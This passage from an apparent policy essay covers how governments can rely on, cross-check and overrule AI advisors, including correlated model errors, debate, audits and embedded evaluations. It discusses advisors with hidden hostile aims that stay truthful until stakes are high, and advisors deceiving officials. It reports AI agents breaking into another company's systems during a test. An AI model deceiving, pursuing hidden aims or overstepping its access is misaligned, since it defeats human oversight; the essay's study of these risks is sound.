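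Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, describes a policy of temporarily banning AI agents while people rebuild their knowledge, then permanently limiting the agents' accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi call this politically infeasible. Applied to advice about survival, the policy would also mean deliberately giving a health ministry worse warnings about pandemics. Having staff answer some cases themselves before consulting the advisor would preserve both the advisor's accuracy and the staff's reason to learn.

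Both the model's creators and its critics favour sharing knowledge more widely. In the model, this always makes people better off. However, the AI accuracy that very large communities can withstand without collapse grows only with the logarithm of their size. Going from ten million people to a hundred million helps only about as much as going from one million to ten million. Better sharing therefore gives a society more time, but it might not keep up with AI that improves quickly.

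### How several weaknesses could reinforce one another

In June 2026, thirty researchers, including Kellin Pelrine, Brian Christian and Yoshua Bengio, published *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which describes three ways AI could damage people's ability to understand the world. AI systems can persuade and manipulate people. They encourage cognitive offloading, in which people leave their thinking to a tool. And when people and AI systems keep learning from each other's output, the range of ideas available to both can narrow.

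The paper argues that these mechanisms probably amplify one another. This might happen to people who check AI advice. For example, a virologist who has stopped analysing sequences is easier to persuade that a dangerous new one is harmless. If developers then train the next advisor on her report, that advisor will be more confident of the same mistake, and her successor will find that the report and the new advisor agree.

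*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model, which suggests that AI's effect on learning depends on the system's design. In the model, AI systems that combine people's knowledge on a particular topic or from a particular place improve learning in every environment the paper considers. Replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. An AI system that updates too quickly can't be relied on to improve learning across many environments.

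Yang and colleagues don't think decline is inevitable. They say AI could improve human reasoning more than any earlier technology, but not by default. They also say it may be necessary to act before institutions lose the capacity to respond. This urgency makes sense if lost skills are hard to rebuild, which is plausible for unwritten knowledge but much less so for the skills of a doctor who is merely out of practice. Optimists dispute the paper's further claim that AI allows people to offload thinking in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies.

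### Writing, calculators and AI tutors

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. People probably did get worse at memorizing long poems, but writing let them accumulate far more knowledge than they could remember. People had similar worries about calculators. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies of schoolchildren and found that calculators did not hinder the development of mathematical skills. When pupils used them in both lessons and tests, their skills improved.

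These are good reasons not to treat every lost skill as a loss of judgement. A civilization is no less safe if its people can't do long division in their heads or its health ministry staff have forgotten how to format a table. But writing made other people's reasoning easier to check, because readers could compare texts and argue with them, whereas an AI advisor's written reasons may not be its real ones.

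A calculator can't try to mislead anyone, and a second calculator or a rough estimate will usually expose a broken one. Arithmetic also never changes, so a society that forgot long division could relearn it from a textbook printed in 1900. In the equation for general knowledge, d would be zero for arithmetic because nothing people had learned would go out of date. A textbook on engineered viruses might be dangerously out of date after five years, so a society that stopped learning about them couldn't simply look up the answers later.

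AI can also teach the skills it displaces. Marchal and colleagues expect AI tutors to adapt to each learner and give more people access to specialist knowledge. Some evidence already supports this. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class on the same material.

The design of an AI advisor strongly affects whether its users keep their own skills. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students got different kinds of help with mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even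 better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had no AI. A society can therefore build AI that preserves human skills, although people in a hurry may prefer the kind that gives them answers.

A good AI tutor makes learning easier but doesn't give people a reason to learn. Krook expects people to lose skills such as critical thinking once AI makes better decisions than they do. Schools and professions can still require practice, as aviation does. The harder problem is that students may later have to check the same system that taught them. If the system wrongly classifies a mutation as harmless, the next generation of virologists will learn this error from it and then approve its advice. If someone has taken control of the system, they could deliberately leave out what students need to know to check it.

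### When nothing outside the advisor can test the answer

The strongest reason for optimism is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. In mathematics, a small and well-understood program can check every step of a formal proof that no human could have found. People need to understand the program and the statement of the theorem, but they don't have to be as clever as whoever wrote the proof. They could hand down that understanding for centuries.

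AI can also do much of the checking itself. A reader of Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* comments that finding out what is true is mostly a matter of tracing claims to their sources and piecing the evidence together, and that AI will make far more of this work possible. An official who could once check ten references in a briefing might have AI check all four hundred. This would greatly ease the shortage of review time, at least for advice based on traceable evidence.

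Checking AI advice has to end in something that people can test without relying on the same advisor, such as a measurement or an experiment. If an advisor says that a virus spreads through the air, scientists can test the claim in a laboratory. If it says that releasing a new vaccine will make an engineered pandemic less likely over the next fifty years, extra AI checks may find gaps in the argument, but they can't show whether the conclusion is true. Officials would have to judge that for themselves, and this is the skill they are most likely to have lost, because they rarely find out whether they used it well.

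Forethought thinks that outside sources of truth, including what people say in other countries, limit how distorted a society's beliefs can become. But AI may make those sources harder to reach, and people with poor information find it harder to recognize better tools. Forethought adds that institutions have usually adapted to new ways of deceiving people, but only at human speed.

Scurvy shows how an outside test can disappear without anyone intending it. Kenneth Carpenter's *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (1986) describes how the Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795 and nearly eliminated the disease. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. By then steamships had made voyages shorter, so few sailors went without fresh food long enough for anyone to notice that the new juice barely worked. When polar explorers developed scurvy, many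 doctors lost faith in citrus juice and blamed tainted meat.

The navy no longer made the long voyages that used to show whether its juice worked, though it still had the old records and nobody had deceived it. Similarly, if an AI advisor prevented nearly all outbreaks, a health ministry's staff could have few left from which to learn whether the advice was still good. Doctors gained a new way to test how to prevent scurvy in 1907, when two Norwegian researchers found that guinea pigs can also develop the disease. Anyone with a few guinea pigs could then find out within weeks which foods prevented it.

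## Whether several AI advisors would fail independently

Many questions about survival cannot be tested with an experiment like the one with guinea pigs, but a government could still check its AI advisor by consulting others. This seems to remove the single point of failure. If each of three advisors misses 1 per cent of dangerous outbreaks, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous outbreak in a million.

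The answer is very different if a tenth of each advisor's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a false claim in the medical papers they all learned from. Engineers call these common-cause failures. All three advisors then miss about one outbreak in 1,000, which makes them ten times as safe as one advisor instead of ten thousand times as safe. Adding a fourth makes almost no difference.

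### Juries that share a mistake

The hope that many advisors will correct one another goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority verdict is right 78 per cent of the time with three members, 92 per cent with eleven, and almost always with 101.

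Shared errors limit how much adding advisors can help. Suppose each advisor is right 75 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of questions, but only 25 per cent of the time on the other tenth, where they have all learned the same falsehood. Their average accuracy is still 70 per cent, but a majority vote of even a million advisors will be wrong on that tenth. On those questions a government would do better to ask one advisor, which has a one-in-four chance of being right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that the failure rate of a very large group equals the share of questions on which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

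According to the same paper, a committee of n members is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters, where γ is the correlation between any two members' votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand advisors are worth about ten independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI models acting as judges was worth only about 2.2 independent votes and did not perform meaningfully better than its best member.

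### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write programs for the same job and combining the programs' outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other, accepted only programs that passed 200 tests, and then ran every program on a million randomly generated cases.

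Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases, but they did so in 1,255. Three or more would have failed together in less than one case, but they did so in 704. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works on paper but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions in place. If so, the tests that AI companies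 run before a release could make their advisors more accurate while increasing the share of remaining errors that the advisors have in common.

Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper says that the programs were short and that the result might not extend to other problems. Voting still helped in the experiment. The average program failed in about 702 of the million cases, while in a group of three programs picked at random, two or more would have failed together in about 37 cases on average, a nineteenfold improvement. Independent failures would have reduced this to about one case in a million, so an engineer who had counted on the resulting six-hundredfold improvement would have built something far more dangerous than intended.

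Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated the test with programs written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the gain expected from independence. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

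### How often AI models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one set of questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed.

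Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to include a tempting wrong answer. Human experts might fall for the same answer too. But shared errors make a vote less useful whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but a government that didn't know the answer could not have known which model to believe.

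How often each pair of advisors fails together doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three advisors each fail in 10 crises out of 100, and any two of them fail together in 4. All three might fail in the same 4 crises, or each pair might fail together in a different 4, so that at least one advisor is right in every crisis. The individual and pairwise failure rates are the same in both cases, but a country that needs only one correct warning is safe in the second and in serious danger in the first.

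*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including American and Chinese companies, all failed on the same problem. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2 per cent. Because there were so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, and an error in the official answers would also make every model appear to fail at once. Still, if the 67 models failed independently, they would almost never all be wrong on the same problem.

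Governments also ask open questions, such as which dangers they have overlooked. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Different models' answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

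Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt will look alike even if they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity, which the earlier paper treated as a sign of convergence. That paper also had no human answers for comparison. Some of the effect survived these checks, and in their own test of 15 newer models, about four answers in five still included the river metaphor. But there were also many rare metaphors, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. A ministry looking for neglected dangers would care most about the rare answers, so it should at least ask for them.

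### Why separate companies build similar advisors

Buying advisors from three companies is weak evidence that they will fail independently, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). Companies train their models on much of the same public text and evaluate them with the same tests. They also build new models from a common base or train them on another model's answers, which can pass on that model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models with the same developer or the same underlying design. Jiang and colleagues suspect shared data and AI-written training text, but can't confirm it because companies keep their training details secret.

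Advisors can also fail together after training if they rely on the same sources. A ministry that gives three advisors the same false case numbers will get three bad forecasts, just as several American agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programs by relying on one informant. Marchal and colleagues expect AI systems to get more of their information from other AI systems, so three advisors might all consult the same fourth system without the ministry knowing.

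For existential risk, the most dangerous shared cause of failure may be a training method that fails to align advanced systems. Suppose three companies use the same method, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it produces advisors with hostile aims. The chance that all three advisors are hostile could then be 5 per cent, instead of about one in 8,000 if the companies used three unrelated methods that each carried that risk. Ordinary tests would not reveal the shared flaw if the advisors answered truthfully until the stakes were high.

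### When more safeguards bring more danger

Redundancy can also create risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

Adding an AI advisor as a safeguard may itself cause a disaster. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. An extra guard at a nuclear site might be working for terrorists. An extra AI advisor needs access to secret files, which gives an attacker another way in. Suppose a country faces one existential threat a century, and each advisor independently has a 1 per cent chance of missing it and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that century by leaking secrets. The country's total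 risk is then about 1.1 per cent with one advisor, 0.21 per cent with two and 0.3 per cent with three. Two advisors are safest in this example because a third adds more risk from leaks than it removes from missed threats, even though the advisors' misses are independent.

People may also take less care when they know others are checking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. If one careful official catches 90 per cent of an advisor's errors and misses 10 per cent, two equally careful officials working independently would miss 1 per cent. But if each relies on the other and catches only 70 per cent, together they miss 9 per cent, almost as many as the one careful official. Three who each catch half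 miss 12.5 per cent, which is more than the one careful official misses.

Scott Sagan's last worry is that people who feel safer take greater risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation of a guarded site to examine all three of his worries. Disloyal guards made security worse after a certain point, and carelessness added to the damage. Overconfidence didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to disloyal guards. Because the simulation relies mostly on Sagan's assumptions, it is better evidence that his argument is consistent than that it is true.

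Bunn replies in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force can also protect itself against traitors, because it has enough people to require two to be present for any critical task. A government could similarly require two AI advisors to approve a dangerous step. This would protect the government from a single hostile advisor, but not from two with the same hidden loyalty.

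### Advisors with opposing interests

Condorcet's jurors are honest, but economists have also studied advisors who know the truth and want to influence the decision. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan consider a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps. For example, if a vaccine maker and a maker of antiviral drugs both exaggerate an epidemic, a health minister learns as much from whichever exaggerates less as from both. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, so the minister would benefit from also hearing an airline association that wants to play down the epidemic. Krishna and Morgan show that the full truth can come out if such opposed experts can answer each other.

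Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two experts can reveal the whole truth even when their biases are very large, if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a minister must decide how much vaccine to buy and how strictly to control the borders. One advisor wants too much vaccine and the other wants borders that are too strict, but neither is biased about the other's issue. The minister should ask the first about borders and the second about vaccine. Neither advisor can gain by lying, because each answer affects only the part of the decision on which that advisor and the minister want the same thing.

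These results support consulting advisors from rival companies or states, but they assume that the decision maker knows each expert's bias and that the experts don't collude. An advisor with a secret loyalty violates the first assumption. Rivals can also share a bias on the question that matters most. For example, two AI companies may both profit if governments rely more heavily on AI, even if they disagree about everything else. A minister who asks both companies' advisors about relying on AI is then in the same position as the minister who asked two drug makers.

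### What real diversity costs

A government that wants its advisors to fail independently has to look for differences that address particular shared causes, and each has a price.

| Source of diversity | Shared failure it could prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different training data | All advisors learn the same falsehood | Each advisor knows less, or someone must pay to collect separate data |
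| A different design or training method | One flaw affects every advisor | Years of research on a system that may be less capable |
| Advisors from rival states | One company or government captures them all | A rival may use its advisor to spy or mislead |
| Human experts, sensors and simple statistical rules | AI systems share a blind spot | Salaries, equipment and slower answers |

Non-AI methods probably offer the most independence, because a sensor that detects a virus in wastewater, for example, doesn't rely on training data from the internet. Human experts are less independent than they seem if they use AI to write their reports. Rival states have the strongest reason to expose each other's deceptions, but their AI advisors may still have learned from the same public text. Chen's pool of models that failed together included both American and Chinese models.

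Diversity can also reduce accuracy. Suppose one advisor is right 95 per cent of the time, and a government adds two independent ones that are each right 80 per cent of the time. The majority will be right 94.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the best advisor alone. The weaker advisors are more useful for flagging possible errors. At least one of the three will be right 99.8 per cent of the time, so a government that investigates every disagreement will seldom miss an error, but it will also investigate many false alarms. Even if three advisors each raised false alarms independently in only 5 per cent of months with no real threat, there would be at least one false alarm in 14 per cent of those months.

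Nobody can fully verify that the advisors are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence for systems that have to be extremely reliable. Since n cases without a failure support an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate, a government would need three million relevant decisions without a joint failure to support the one-in-a-million rate that independence among three advisors seems to imply. It would have to start again after every major update. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a less ambitious test, which compares how 38 models answer open-ended prompts to find pairs whose failures on other tasks are more independent. A government could still use such measurements to avoid buying two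 near-copies, even if they can't show how often its advisors would fail together in a rare crisis.

### Would disagreeing advisors make cooperation harder?

Independence may be a disadvantage when governments need to act together, which is why Goldhaber wants advisors to share common ground. If one country's advisor estimates a 5 per cent chance that a rival is breaking a treaty and another country's advisor estimates 40 per cent, each government may suspect the other of choosing an advisor whose answers suit it.

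Goldhaber suggests in a footnote that good reasoning might produce common ground by itself, citing Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Under the theorem, perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's conclusion and both know that they know it. Real advisors, he adds, are not perfectly rational. Still, the theorem suggests a way to keep some of the benefits of both independence and common ground. Advisors could reach their first conclusions separately, so that one advisor's mistake doesn't spread to the rest, and then exchange evidence. If they still disagree, their reasons may show whether they have different facts or different assumptions. Agreement after the exchange is weaker evidence than agreement before it, because one persuasive advisor may have misled the others.

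How much independence hinders cooperation also depends on how many governments have to agree. Suppose a treaty would prevent a catastrophe, and each of ten governments follows an independent advisor with a 95 per cent chance of recommending it. If all ten must sign, the treaty has only a 60 per cent chance of taking effect, compared with 95 per cent if they share one advisor. If seven signatures are enough, independent advisors give it a 99.9 per cent chance, while a shared advisor still leaves a 5 per cent chance that all ten governments reject it.

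## How a society can challenge, overrule or replace its AI advisors

A government that sees its advisors disagree, or suspects that they share a mistake, needs to be able to act on its doubts. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge or overrule an advisor's advice, and to have the advisor corrected, retrained or replaced. People can challenge advice if they can see the evidence behind it and make somebody listen to their objections. They can overrule it if refusing won't end their careers or harm their country more than it can bear.

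### Powers that exist only on paper

A society can have the legal power to challenge, overrule or replace its AI advisors but be unable to use it in practice. Before OpenAI released its model GPT-5.5, Britain's AI Security Institute had the task of testing the safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

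The power to overrule advice can disappear in the same way. In the imaginary trading country, ministers kept their right to overrule the advisor but no longer dared to use it. Similarly, a contract that lets a ministry dismiss its advisor at a month's notice is little use if only the advisor can read twenty years of the ministry's case records.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) warns of "unauditable authority", which arises when AI systems are opaque, make more decisions than anyone can review, and are hard for outsiders to examine. It also describes how people can overwhelm the channels for making objections. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections. AI can now write thousands of different, plausible objections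 at almost no cost. A health ministry that promised to answer every objection to its pandemic advice might never find the important ones. Fees and complicated forms would reduce the number, but they would mainly exclude people with little money or time. Panels of randomly chosen citizens are harder to flood, because nobody can volunteer for them.

### How misplaced trust locks in

Trust lock-in is Forethought's term for misplaced trust in a tool when that trust sustains itself. It can begin when ministries adopt a mediocre tool because nothing better exists yet, and officials come to trust it because their colleagues use it. When a better tool appears, officials ask the advisor they already have whether to switch. The advisor's developer profits if they stay, so its answer may praise the old tool and disparage the new one. By then the ministries have also trained their staff and organized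 their records around the old tool, which makes switching expensive.

Sensible people can keep a worse AI advisor in place. Suppose a better advisor would save a ministry £3 million a year, but switching costs £10 million. Over ten years the ministry would come out £20 million ahead. A minister who expects to stay for two years would see only £6 million in savings, so she leaves the decision to her successor, who reasons the same way.

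These problems can arise without bad intentions, but someone with an agenda could also build a biased tool and present it as neutral. Forethought worries most about tools that people trust to settle what is true. Building a good one used to require editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organizations tend to have more of. Once AI can do most of the development, the main requirement will be computing power, which anyone with enough money can buy.

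Forethought's main remedy is to make tools open to audit, so that outsiders can study a tool's inner workings, measure its behavior and use a record to settle disputes about it. It also wants organizations with no interest in profit or political influence to build the tools. Few of them can afford to, so it suggests that the others publish evaluations of existing tools, which costs less and gives the large developers a reason to improve. Forethought also encourages early adoption in some fields, even though this could invite lock-in. It argues that some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, and that people who worry about misplaced trust shouldn't leave that advantage to others.

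These remedies help people discover when their trust is misplaced, but they do less to reduce the cost of switching advisors. The minister in the example could read an excellent independent evaluation and still not switch. She would be more likely to switch if the law required advisors to store records in a format that rivals can read, which might cut the cost from £10 million to £2 million.

### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

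If people can't find the flaw in a piece of advice, another AI system may be able to help. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human judges which gave more true and useful information. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole question, because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case until the argument narrows to something the judge can check, such as one measurement in a laboratory report. In a small test, a judging program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them.

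In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about covid-19 more accurately after two AI systems had argued for opposite sides than after a single AI system had advised them. The improvement was smaller for people who began with sceptical views about the disease than for those with mainstream views.

The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026 are a reason for caution about debate, because participants could barely tell who was making things up, and a debater might win simply by making more claims. But nobody in those experiments faced an opponent who could point out false claims, as a debater would.

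A dishonest debater can also hide an error in a very long argument. Suppose it presents a thousand plausible steps, one of which is false. Its opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the bad step, and a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The first must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The paper proves that an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, which may not always be the case for arguments about human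 survival.

Debate is therefore best at catching false claims that a rival can recognize and a judge can check. It misses errors that both systems share, and it may miss options that neither has a reason to mention. For example, two advisors could argue well about whether to close the airports without either mentioning that the best policy would be to distribute masks.

### Official dissenters

Intelligence agencies have tried assigning people to argue against the prevailing view. Israel's military intelligence set up a small unit to do this after failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. Israeli media have reported that the head of this unit warned several times in the weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas might attack. If so, the unit did its job, but its superiors were free to ignore it.

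Dissent also depends on what the dissenters know. In the American estimate of October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It did not dissent from the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories, because doubts about the informant Curveball had not reached the people who might have objected.

Dissenters can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside critics, called Team B, reassess Soviet military strength, and many of their conclusions turned out to be exaggerated. People assigned to dissent may also be less useful than sincere dissenters. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that a sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking in a group than someone told to argue the other side.

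A government could give a few specialists the same files as its AI advisor and ask them for the best case against each major recommendation. This would catch assumptions that everyone else has stopped noticing, but not a forged file, and it achieves nothing if ministers don't read the objections. Requiring ministers to answer in writing before they act would at least create a record of who ignored them.

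### Publishing the advisor's reasons

Publishing the advice that AI systems give lets many more people check it for mistakes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a newspaper misleads its readers in public, where rivals can challenge it, whereas conversations with AI systems are private. If an advisor tells forty ministries the same falsehood in confidential briefings, no outsider will notice the pattern. A public register of the advice and its sources would expose invented citations and forged studies, and it might show that an advisor consistently favours its owner's products.

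Publishing an AI advisor's reasons would reveal much less if the advisor gave good reasons for advice it had chosen for other reasons. Governments also can't publish everything. An assessment of how a terrorist might spread a virus would be useful to terrorists, so the advice that matters most for survival is often the hardest to scrutinize publicly. A government could show such assessments to a few specialists with security clearance from outside the ministry, and publish them when they are no longer dangerous.

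### Practising without the advisor

People can refuse an advisor's recommendation, or dismiss the advisor, only if they have some other way to decide. By 2006, the United States Naval Academy had stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars because ships had satellite navigation. It resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. A few hours of teaching won't make students as accurate as satellite navigation, but it might let them get a ship home without it.

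A health ministry could turn off its advisor for two days every quarter, without warning, and have its staff handle a realistic outbreak exercise. This would take about 3 per cent of the working year. It would show whether the ministry could cope with a breakdown, a cyberattack or a supplier that suddenly tripled its prices. It would also directly measure how much the ministry depends on the advisor, because a ministry that failed the exercise would struggle to use its right to dismiss the advisor.

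Exercises are much less likely to reveal advice that has been slightly wrong for years. If the staff learned virology from the advisor and use data it selected, they may repeat its mistakes even when working without it. The exercises should therefore include some cases where outsiders collected the evidence and know the answer. Regular practice also slows the loss of skill that would otherwise make the fallback useless.

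### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal power to change an AI model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

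The Act's voluntary code of practice comes closer than most rules to covering the quality of advice. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it asks companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including manipulation of people who make high-stakes decisions. That would cover an advisor that deceives a health minister, but not one that is simply wrong about a virus. For uses it classes as high-risk, the Act also requires that human supervisors be able to disregard or override a system's output. But it exempts systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so it would not protect a president deciding whether a missile warning is real. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that such laws mostly address harm to individuals and have few tools for problems like a whole society's reliance on one model.

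American states have concentrated on audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes auditors' access to confidential information as becoming a legal obligation, and mentions Illinois's SB 315, which the governor has signed. AVERI, an AI auditing institute that backed the bill, has defined four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies' safety and security practices. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors where people could also report an auditor's misconduct. The register would help people judge auditors, and audits of safety practices help them judge developers, but a ministry could not use either to find out how good a model's epidemic forecasts are.

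The American federal government relies on companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement. The accord is voluntary and does not establish a common auditor or a standard testing method. Its examples concern hacking and biological and chemical threats. Monitoring for alignment might reveal an advisor that pursues its own aims, but the accord does not provide for checking whether advice is correct. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal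 task force will report on the risks and opportunities of AI by early February 2027, within 120 days of its creation on 4 October.

### Outsiders inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Two months earlier, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

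Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined information, and METR can publicly dispute those cuts. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

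Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis.

A separate METR review, published on 5 November, shows that outsiders with access to a company's internal data can correct its public account. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it called the estimate very uncertain. It also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, found that the public report understated the acceleration.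 But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic said the details could help other companies speed up their own development, which may be true, but readers can't check that either.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run. The company Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

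The fourth group, Transluce, will examine something closer to the quality of advice. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without really doing the task). A good review would help a government judge how far to trust a clean test result as evidence of an advisor's honesty. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and honesty is only one part of good advice.

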